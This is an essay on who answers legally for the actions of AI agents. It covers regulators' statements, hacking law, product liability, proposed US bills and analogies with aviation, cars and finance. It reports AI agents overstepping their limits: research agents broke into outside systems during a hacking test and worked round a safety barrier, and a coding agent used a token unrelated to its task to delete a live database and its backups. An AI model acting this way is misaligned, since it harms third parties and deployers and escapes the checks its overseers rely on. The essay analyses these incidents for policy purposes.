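Suppose the online shop's agent emails a customer's address to a stranger. The agent caused the harm, but so did the engineer who gave it access to the addresses and the developer whose model sent the email. Most accidents have several causes like this. Liability means that a court orders someone to pay compensation or convicts them of a crime. A company answerable to a regulator has to explain what happened, show what precautions it took and accept a sanction if they were inadequate, even if no customer lost anything.

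These burdens often fall on different people. In Tempe, Uber's software did not recognize that Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road, but only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Knight Capital had to answer to the SEC for its poor controls, although the money it lost was mostly its own.

### The argument that autonomy excuses no one

On 30 October 2026, the four regulators in the DRCF published a joint statement explaining how existing law applies to personal agents, such as those that shop or book travel for an individual. According to JD Supra's *DRCF Paper On The Future Of Agentic AI*, the regulators had already written in March that an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law does not change because its agent is autonomous, and the joint statement starts from the same principle. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026)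 reports that Richard Nevinson of the Information Commission's Office (ICO) said in early October that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe a duty, pay a fine or defend a lawsuit.
2. Existing duties bind the business, whatever means it uses to do its work.
3. The business chose to use the agent and decides what it may do.
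4. The business therefore answers for what the agent does, even if nobody there intended or foresaw it.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but no court seems likely to rule differently. A legislature could make agents legal persons, as the European Parliament suggested in 2017 for the most advanced robots. But an agent with no money could not compensate anyone, so the change would mainly help companies that wanted to avoid paying.

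It is less certain that an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense, a question that the law firm Bristows raises. A human agent, such as a shop's buyer, can normally commit the business only within the authority that the business gave or appeared to give them. If the shop's AI agent offers a customer a 90% discount, the shop may argue that it never authorised the offer. The customer could reply that the shop put the agent on its website and let it quote prices.

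The claim that existing duties bind the business is strongest in consumer law, which mostly concerns whether a business treated its customers fairly. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they answer for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) extends this to agents that another company designed or supplied, and warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A contract can make the supplier reimburse the business, but SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that the business remains liable to the regulator.

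The comparison with an employee is less helpful when an agent acts far outside its task. In 2014 an auditor with a grudge against his employer, the supermarket chain Morrisons, published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than the company's business. A company whose agent had broken into another firm's systems might try the same argument. It shouldn't succeed, since an agent has no private life, but the case shows that employers are not liable for everything their employees do, so the victim in a private lawsuit would probably do better to argue that the company itself had been careless.

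The third premise, that the business decides what the agent may do, is truer of a large bank than of a small shop. The shop can deny its agent access to the backups, but it can't find out how often the model ignores instructions. The CMA expects a business to check that its supplier has trained the agent properly. A shop with five staff can ask for assurances but can do little to test them.

Inside a company, the same reasoning can place responsibility on someone too junior. Management guidance often recommends naming one owner for each agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) objects that this person may be the nearest employee, who approved the system but did not design it and cannot inspect or stop it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs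 an impact. Vasquez is an example, despite having been distracted. The regulators' argument avoids this problem if the person named is senior enough to change how the company uses the agent.

In the United States, the FTC reaches a similar conclusion from a 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Lina Khan, then its chair, said in 2023 that there was no AI exemption from existing law, and the agency's current inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic use the same power. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the injury. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it use this power against the hotel group Wyndham, whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal guests' card details. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can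 obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

### Where the law requires intent

The argument is weakest in criminal law. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or knew that they were doing it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap, because its basic offence requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised.

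Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if the reports on the breach had described OpenAI employees instead of AI agents, they would read "like a criminal indictment". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it adds the one element prosecutors lack, a person who knew what was happening. Leonard Bailey, former head of the US Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands.

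Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agent broke into someone's systems could plausibly plead ignorance, and that after several such incidents, a developer that lets it happen again is acting knowingly. English common law used to treat dogs similarly. An owner was liable for a bite only after learning that the dog was dangerous, whereas the keeper of a wolf was liable from the start. SmarterArticles describes a Harvard proposal to sort AI agents in a similar way, so that whoever controls an agent is liable for it.

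Kajunju's argument works better in a civil claim for carelessness. A developer may know that agents sometimes attack outsiders but not know that one of its own is entering a particular server tonight, and the criminal statute is concerned with the second kind of knowledge. Lawyers usually call a developer reckless if it knows of the general risk and takes it without good reason. The statute mentions recklessness only for damage that follows an intentional break-in.

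### When a product escapes its maker

Under product liability, a victim has to prove only that a product was defective and caused the damage, so the question of intent does not arise. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a maker can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

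The older directive had a similar defence. In 2001 the EU's Court of Justice explained that it mainly protected makers whose product someone else had removed from the manufacturing process, for example by stealing a prototype from a factory. OpenAI could compare its research model to that prototype, since it had not supplied the model to anyone and did not want its agents to leave the test. The comparison is imperfect because nobody stole the model, and it kept running on OpenAI's own computers while its agents attacked others.

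The Court has also read the defence narrowly. The 2001 case concerned a Danish hospital that had made a defective fluid and used it to prepare a kidney for transplant. The hospital argued that the fluid had not been put into circulation because it never left the premises, and the Court disagreed. A claimant could cite this case against a developer that uses an unreleased model internally. But the hospital was treating a patient, whereas OpenAI was running a test only for itself, so a court could well accept the defence for an escaped research model. The defence would be harder to accept for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, which OpenAI was already selling.

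In the incidents known so far, the directive's limits on who can claim, and for what, matter more than the defence. Only individuals can sue under it, and they can't recover for the loss of data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face would therefore have no claim under the directive even if OpenAI had no defence.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close the gap in criminal law, according to Targeted News Service. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The bill would make both developers and operators (roughly, deployers) criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

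*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US Senate bill on liability for hacking by AI agents. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could both bring cases. Senator Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

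Prosecutors could have applied this bill to the July 2026 breach much more easily than the present statute. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did so. The case would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. OpenAI could cite the sandbox and the repairs of early July, while a prosecutor could cite the alert of 27 June and the decision to restart the tests with the same software store.

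Hawley argues that an agent is a product, and that a company that makes a product recklessly should answer for the damage. The words "should have known" go further than recklessness and cover negligence, a failure to notice a risk that a careful company would have noticed. Negligence is a common basis for compensation but an unusual one for prison. Since nearly every leading model can now hack to some degree, most developers would meet this part of the test automatically. Their liability would then depend on whether they took "reasonable" precautions, and no agreed standard yet defines those for an agent.

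Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help, because laws of this kind are meant to be neutral about technology. Other objections are political. At the hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Rules that apply only to American developers could slow them, but that is a weak reason to let a company make the victim of a break-in bear the cost. A stronger, more practical objection is that the threat of prison would make companies even more reluctant to disclose their own incidents.

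Two other bills focus on compensation. Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, written with the Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so people could bring product liability claims, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers. Ohm told senators that state law on compensation and the FTC's powers could already do a good deal, but also urged them to adopt strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

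Strict civil liability seems to suit dangerous tests better than criminal liability for negligence. A developer would have a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought of, and nobody would have to prove what its staff knew. The developer would also have to pay for some accidents that nobody could have prevented. That is easier to justify for a company that chose to run the test than for a shop using an ordinary product.

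### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain faced a similar gap with self-driving cars. Many driving offences assume that a person drove badly, but someone who has properly handed control to the car is not driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed a long review by the Law Commissions, requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity". This company answers for how the car drives itself, and must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job.

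While the car is driving itself, the person in charge of it can't be prosecuted for how it drives. That person must still insure the car and take over when it gives a proper warning. Provided they respond to the warning, the law therefore protects them from becoming a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

The Act also removes the need to prove intent. A car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver. The authorities can then order the company to fix the fault, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. This is close to Ohm's substitution of an employee for an agent, but it leads to penalties from a regulator instead of a criminal conviction. A company or responsible manager can still face criminal penalties for withholding safety information or giving false information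 about safety.

Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so victims don't have to wait while companies argue about fault. The government planned to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

Agents would be harder to cover than cars. A company that seeks authorisation for a car can test the whole vehicle and vouch for it. An agent's model, software and tools may come from three companies, and a fourth may combine them in a way the other three haven't seen.

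### Four companies and one deleted database

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account. The company was using Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent hit a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

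To do this, the agent used a password-like token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's system accepted it for any operation, including deletion. In nine seconds, one command wiped the live data and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. Railway later recovered the data, but in the meantime PocketOS's customers lost access to recent bookings.

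| Company | Part in the accident | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer of the model | Trained the model more firmly to stop and ask before deleting anything |
| Cursor | Supplier of the agent | Blocked destructive commands or required approval outside the model's control |
| Railway | Supplier of the cloud service | Limited the token, delayed the deletion and kept backups elsewhere |
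| PocketOS | Deployer | Kept the token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup with another provider |

Any one of these changes would probably have prevented the loss or made it trivial, so causation alone can't settle who should pay. PocketOS's customers had a contract with the company, so they would seek compensation from it first. PocketOS could then try to recover from its suppliers, but software companies' standard terms usually exclude liability for such losses or cap it at a small sum.

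The other laws would add little. The new EU directive excludes business data. The agent was working for PocketOS and used PocketOS's own token, so the deletion was hardly the kind of break-in the Hawley–Murphy bill is aimed at. Unless the lost records included personal data, it is quite possible that no company had to answer to any authority for the deletion.

If a law like the Automated Vehicles Act required one company to answer for an agent, Cursor would be closest to a carmaker, because it combined the model with tools and sold the result. But Cursor did not control the token or know where Railway kept the backups, and Anthropic knew even less about either. Railway could have prevented the deletion most easily, since delaying deletions briefly would have protected its customers from careless people as well as agents. But Railway did not choose to use an agent, and it would be odd to make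 a cloud company answer for every agent its customers use.

The deployer is therefore the most workable first choice for agents used in business. PocketOS chose the combination and was the only one of the four that could have seen all of it. If it were answerable to outsiders, they would have one company to approach. The rule would be unfair unless deployers could recover their losses from a supplier whose part had failed, and legislators might have to override some of the contract terms that prevent this. Compulsory insurance could help, as it does for cars.

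Responsibility should probably be assigned differently for personal agents. A consumer who asks an agent to book a hotel can't examine its tools or permissions, so the company that sells the agent is better placed to answer for what it does. In tests like OpenAI's, the developer is also the deployer, so it has nobody to share responsibility with.

A US Senate bill on consumer agents, S. 5051, would support this arrangement with common methods for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects disputes about liability under the bill when an agent follows an ambiguous instruction, exceeds its authority through an error or obeys text planted by an attacker. Identifying the agent would help a victim find the right company, but the law would still have to specify what that company owes.

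### Banks and brokers

Financial firms have less room to dispute who is responsible for an agent's actions, because a regulator already licenses them. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that Britain's FCA reminded firms in November that the business and its senior managers keep their duties when the firm uses agents.

Under British rules, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine the manager for failing to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not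 made sure that the main supplier was ready for the move.

The case is a useful precedent for agents that a bank buys from a supplier. Abarca had not built the system, and the supplier had confirmed that it was ready, but regulators expected a senior manager to test that confirmation. Holding a senior manager responsible is fairer than blaming the nearest employee, because the manager has the power to delay a launch. But the manager is judged on whether they took reasonable steps, and nobody yet knows which steps are reasonable for an agent.

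American bank regulators' guidance of April 2026, SR 26-2, covers how banks should manage the risk of models, such as those that estimate losses on loans. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, so it does not specify how often a bank should test an agent or how independent the testers must be. Banks still have to operate safely, and under guidance from 2023, hiring another company does not reduce their responsibility.

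Brokers have somewhat more guidance. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, holds that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, including the rule that a firm must supervise its business. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that agents may act beyond the authority a user intended, and that their many steps can make a result hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions, restricting what they can do and deciding where a person should be involved. A broker could therefore choose different controls if it could defend them.

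Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee the risks, and each firm would keep an inventory of its uses of AI and apply stronger controls to those that could do more harm. Singapore also has a separate, voluntary framework for agents in all industries, which is likewise based on the principle that people remain accountable.

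The Financial Stability Board consulted on sound practices for AI in 2026. It can't bind firms, but its members include the main central banks and regulators, who often adopt its recommendations. JPMorganChase pointed out in its reply that a deployer can record only what its supplier reveals. This is a weakness in the usual approach, because a regulator may hold a bank fully responsible for evidence that another company controls. Large banks can demand that evidence in a contract, but small ones may have to accept the supplier's terms or do without the agent.

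The various positions agree well enough to suggest what a financial firm should be able to show after an accident:

- which senior manager was responsible for the agent, and what that manager did to oversee it
- what the agent could do, on whose behalf, and who approved those permissions
- how the firm tested the agent itself, beyond relying on the supplier's assurances
- what the agent did, and how the firm would have noticed and stopped a mistake
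- how affected customers could complain and get their money back

None of this guidance specifies how many of an agent's decisions a person must check, or how a bank and its suppliers should share the cost when each made a mistake. It is also unclear who bears the loss when the agent belongs to the customer. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a person who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Under British payment rules, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, usually by the end of the next working day. The customer here authorised the agent to pay but never approved the price. If the payment counts as authorised, the customer has to seek the money from the hotel or the agent's supplier. If it doesn't, the bank has to cover a mistake by an agent it neither chose nor supervised.

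## Whether accidents in other sectors are a sound basis for rules on agents

Most proposals for regulating AI agents borrow from aviation, road transport or finance. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Accidents reveal hazards that testing missed.
2. The rules that regulators wrote after those accidents reduced harm.
3. AI agents resemble the earlier systems in the respects that made the rules work.
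4. Similar rules will therefore help with agents.

### What accidents reveal

The Comet airliner crashes of 1954 are a clear case of engineers learning something new from accidents. The makers had tested the cabin for metal fatigue, but earlier pressure tests had unintentionally strengthened the section they used, so only the crashes showed how soon a cabin in service would crack.

Often someone inside the company has seen the hazard before the accident. One of Boeing's test pilots had been slow to respond to a fault like the one that later brought down two 737 MAX aircraft, and OpenAI's staff found their agents' message board in May 2026. In such cases it is mainly outsiders who learn from the accident, and regulators could have learned the same thing earlier from near-miss reports or from staff who felt free to talk.

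Accidents also reveal only hazards that have already caused harm. Few businesses yet let agents move large sums of money unsupervised, so the lack of a famous accident with payments is weak evidence that agents can handle them safely.

### Whether the rules reduced harm

The risk of dying on a flight has roughly halved every ten years. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, as MIT News' *Study* reports.

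The decline is so steady that it is hard to credit any single rule with it. If the risk halves in the decade after a new rule, it might well have halved anyway. Barnett suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, training, and the work of the FAA and the NTSB. There is some evidence that institutions matter. In the latest period, the countries with the worst records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the safest group, but the two groups also differ in wealth and airports.

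*What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?* (Semmens and Kresich, 1987) raised the same difficulty about American roads, where accident rates had long been falling.

A second difficulty is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regulators usually act after a bad period. The US Federal Highway Administration warns that a site with unusually many accidents will probably have fewer in the next period even if nobody changes anything there. If agents break into fewer companies in 2027 than in 2026, people may wrongly credit a new law for the drop.

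Researchers can correct for long-term trends and regression to the mean if they have enough data. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) did so and estimated that mobile speed cameras in North Yorkshire and York had cut casualties by 36%.

People may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of compulsory safety devices in this way. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some of this behaviour, but the engineering benefit of the devices seemed to far outweigh it. A shop might similarly give a certified agent wider permissions than it would an uncertified one.

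The evidence is therefore good for some measures, such as speed cameras, and weak for others, such as flight recorders. A flight recorder doesn't prevent accidents by itself. Its value depends on what investigators learn from it and what regulators then change, so researchers can't use accident rates to isolate its effect.

### Romano's critique of laws passed in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that legislators write bad laws in the months after a disaster because they know too little and feel they must act. Her *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) examines the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts. The Senate was in no hurry to pass the bill until the WorldCom scandal broke on 26 June 2002, and Congress passed it the following month. The Act banned auditors from selling many other services to their clients, an idea of a former SEC chairman's that had failed less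 than two years earlier.

Romano counted the studies of these measures. Of 25 studies of auditors' other services, 19 suggested that the ban on those services was unnecessary, mostly because they found no harm to audit quality. Ten of 16 studies of audit committees found no benefit from making every member independent. Romano's critique matters for AI because the White House Accord also relies on a committee of independent directors.

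Romano later proposed an "iron law" of financial regulation. After a crisis, Congress always legislates, adopts ready-made proposals that may not fit the problem, and then finds the result hard to repeal. Romano (2024) tested part of this in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, using 25 important American banking laws from 1927 to 2010. Congress passed ten of them during three financial crises or within two years of a crisis ending. Those periods cover only about a quarter of the years, so crises seem to prompt legislation. The crisis laws were also more complex and led to more regulation, though one of the three crises had a much smaller effect.

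But Congress passed the other fifteen laws outside these periods, which fits poorly with the claim in Romano's earlier *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that major financial laws are "invariably crisis driven". Romano also accepts that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a study of seven laws from 1913 to 2020, disputes the pattern itself. It found that close elections and a bank merger could also prompt major legislation, and that proposals usually changed a good deal before they passed.

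In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the law professor John Coffee (2012) argues that financial reform tends to follow a crash because reformers rarely win at any other time. Investors are scattered and badly organised, while the financial industry is rich and organised. Once the crisis passes, the industry regains its influence and enforcement weakens, a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". If Coffee is right, the alternative to a flawed law after a crisis is usually no law. People whom AI agents might harm are at least as scattered as investors.

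Other defenders point to results. Coates (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, told Congress about a 2005 survey in which 83% of large companies' finance chiefs agreed that the Act had raised investors' confidence, though only 33% agreed that it had reduced fraud. Companies corrected their published accounts more often at first, as audits improved, and less often later. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) had been more cautious in *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies. They concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but that the evidence the Act had caused this was weak. They could not say whether its benefits exceeded its costs, which is hard to judge because prevented frauds, unlike audit fees, cannot be counted.

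Neither side has proved its case. Romano's studies mostly predate the Act, so they compare companies that chose their own arrangements and can't show what happens when a law imposes them. Coates's surveys record only opinions. But Romano's claim that such laws are hard to change looks too strong. In 2007 the auditing regulator that the Act created relaxed its most expensive requirement, and companies told the SEC that this had cut their costs by 25% or more a year. Congress had given the regulator that power, setting a good precedent for leaving technical details about agents to rules that an authority can revise.

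Judging by the corrected accounts, the number of known incidents will probably rise once developers have to report them, even if agents are becoming safer.

### How closely agents resemble the earlier systems

| Point of comparison | Aircraft, cars and trading | AI agents | Rules most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An airliner changes little after approval; software in cars and trading changes more often | The model or its tools may change within weeks | Certification before use |
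| Purpose | Usually one, such as carrying passengers | Almost any task on a computer | Standards for tests |
| Exposure | Somebody counts flights, miles or trades | No public count of tasks | Judging whether a rule works |
| Failure | Mostly breakdowns and mistakes | Also the pursuit of a goal around a barrier | Sandboxes, logs and stop controls |
| Operators | Pilots, drivers and brokers need licences | Almost anyone can run an agent | Training and withdrawal of permission |

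Frequent updates are a serious problem for certification, one that aviation has not solved for its own AI. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) finds that traditional certification doesn't work for technology this opaque and unpredictable. Standards bodies have started with less critical uses, such as planning routes and maintenance. Self-driving cars are a more useful precedent. Waymo updates its software, and the authorities supervise it largely through permits and crash reports, which still work when the design changes.

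The variety of tasks agents perform makes it harder to write a test for them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still treats aviation and clinical trials as useful models, but concedes that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. A regulator could narrow the problem by setting tests for particular permissions, such as making payments or deleting data, whatever the agent's task.

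OpenAI's agents looked for a way round a safety barrier, which an aircraft wing doesn't do, and they found another flaw after engineers repaired the first. Finance is a closer match than aviation because banks and traders also look for ways round rules. Romano lists their responses to rules among the reasons financial regulation goes wrong. Financial regulators therefore limit a firm's total risk as well as banning particular practices. The comparison is still imperfect because agents don't fear prison, as a trader may.

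Licensing everyone who uses an agent would be impractical. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and an authority could supervise those companies much as aviation regulators supervise airlines. Rules like those for motorists, with a few simple duties and compulsory insurance, would suit the many small deployers better.

Researchers who favour borrowing from aviation mostly want its procedures rather than its engineering standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends aviation's thorough documentation, outside validation and clear responsibility, but concedes that the sector's technical standards may not apply. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues more narrowly that aviation's requirements can carry over to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, because a document stays fixed once written, but not to the system itself.

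*Beyond Training* (2026) argues for separating operators, regulators and investigators, as aviation does, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It finds that aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals each offer only partial lessons.

These papers rely on analogy, and none measures whether a rule borrowed from another sector has worked on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, describes the research on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic". The agreement on procedures still has some value because procedures depend less on the technology. For example, an independent investigator needs access and records to examine either an aircraft wing or an AI model.

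### What Waymo can count and agents' users can't

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because it knows how far they have driven. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that over 271 million driverless miles the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives the reduction as 82%. Together, the two figures imply the following:

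Human drivers: 841 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1,026 injury crashes, or 3.8 per million miles

Waymo: 1,026 − 841 = 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of activity, in this case miles driven. Without the mileage, 185 injury crashes would look like a poor record.

Waymo made this comparison itself, but independent research also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo vehicles and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If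 You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

Even 271 million miles are too few to show whether the death rate differs from that of human drivers. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three deaths if humans drove that distance.

Nobody can do a similar calculation for agents in ordinary use. California alleges more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, but they can't be converted into a rate without the number of tests. Anthropic's search of its test records comes closer. It found that agents had entered three organisations' systems in about 141,000 runs, or one per 47,000. But those were hacking tests with a faulty set-up, so the rate is almost no guide to the risk from an agent doing ordinary work, such as repairing a checkout page.

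A good denominator for agents' incident rates would be completed and attempted tasks, counted separately for each dangerous permission. A regulator could then track unauthorised deletions per million tasks in which the agent could delete something. Counting individual actions would be worse because an agent that took a hundred steps would look safer than one that did the same job in ten. Air traffic control offers a model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes regulators who track incidents per flight operation, while the organisations themselves also log software errors that did no harm.

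The developer knows roughly how much people use its model, and the deployer knows what the agent could access, so a law would have to collect figures from both. The American order on self-driving crashes requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. There is also no human error rate to compare agents with, because nobody counts how often engineers delete databases by mistake.

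Testing can fill part of the gap, but rare failures need many tests. If each trial has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives a rough upper limit:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the shop's agent makes no improper deletions in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. At 100 tasks a day, the shop might then lose something every three or four days. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which they were not in the July 2026 breach, because the agents worked together.

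### Rules that fit the last accident

A rule that works well in another sector and suits agents can still address the wrong danger. *Dodd-Frank* (2013) criticises the American financial reform law of 2010 as more an elaborate reaction to the last crisis than an attempt to correct its underlying causes. Legislators who have spent months reading about agents that escaped from a hacking test will tend to write rules about such tests, but the next serious accident might involve an agent that misread an invoice while acting within its permissions.

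Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date and requiring a review before then, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) explains. Romano and Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, recommend this because markets keep changing after legislators have acted on poor information. Legislators face the same problem with AI, which changes faster. But Coffee's account suggests that the law would expire after public attention had faded, when the industry could end it just by blocking a renewal. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would avoid this, provided that a regulator could change the details without returning to the legislature.

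Rules about general abilities also stay relevant longer than rules about particular faults. An agent's log is useful after almost any accident, while a ban on one kind of software store would have mattered only for the July accident.

### Acting before anyone is harmed

Aviation could learn from crashes because the harm from each one was limited to the people on board and nearby. Some people who work on AI risk fear accidents too large to learn from, such as an agent disabling a power grid or helping to release a dangerous virus, so they consider it reckless to wait for the evidence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal, taken from nuclear safety, that would require a developer to show beforehand that its work kept certain risks below a set threshold. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Soares that recent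 incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate".

The objection is that legislators who act before an accident know even less than those Romano criticises. Without a denominator, they would largely be guessing at a threshold for risk. Delay can also lead to deaths. If regulators had kept Waymo's cars off the road until somebody proved them safer than human drivers, there would have been 841 more injury crashes, by Waymo's own estimate.

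But regulators had options between a ban and no rules. They let driverless cars onto public roads in stages, under permits they could withdraw, and the mileage that now supports Waymo's case came from those stages. Developers could expand agents' permissions in the same way. Acting early is easiest to justify where the harm would be huge and irreversible. It is reasonable to wait and learn more before regulating an agent that might delete a shop's product photographs.

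### The case for existing law and voluntary commitments

Some officials and companies think no new law is needed. A European Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Britain's digital regulators likewise hold that a business's existing duties cover what its agents do. Relying on general duties has advantages, because they apply to kinds of accident that nobody has thought of and regulators can use them immediately.

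Some critics think the problem is enforcement rather than gaps in the law. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote that requests for information were a necessary first step but would not be enough to enforce the Act. If these critics are right, hiring more engineers would achieve more than passing a new statute.

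The case for voluntary commitments is that companies understand their own systems and can change their precautions quickly. Under the EU's voluntary code, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Finance offers some support for relying on such promises. Coates told Congress that most private companies adopt financial controls without being forced to, and that many pay for audits of those controls because audits reassure lenders and make borrowing cheaper.

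A lender can refuse a loan, but Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's hacking tests and didn't know they were taking place. Voluntary assurance is most likely to work between a developer and its business customers, who can demand evidence and take their money elsewhere. It is much less likely to protect outsiders, who were most of the known victims of escaped agents.
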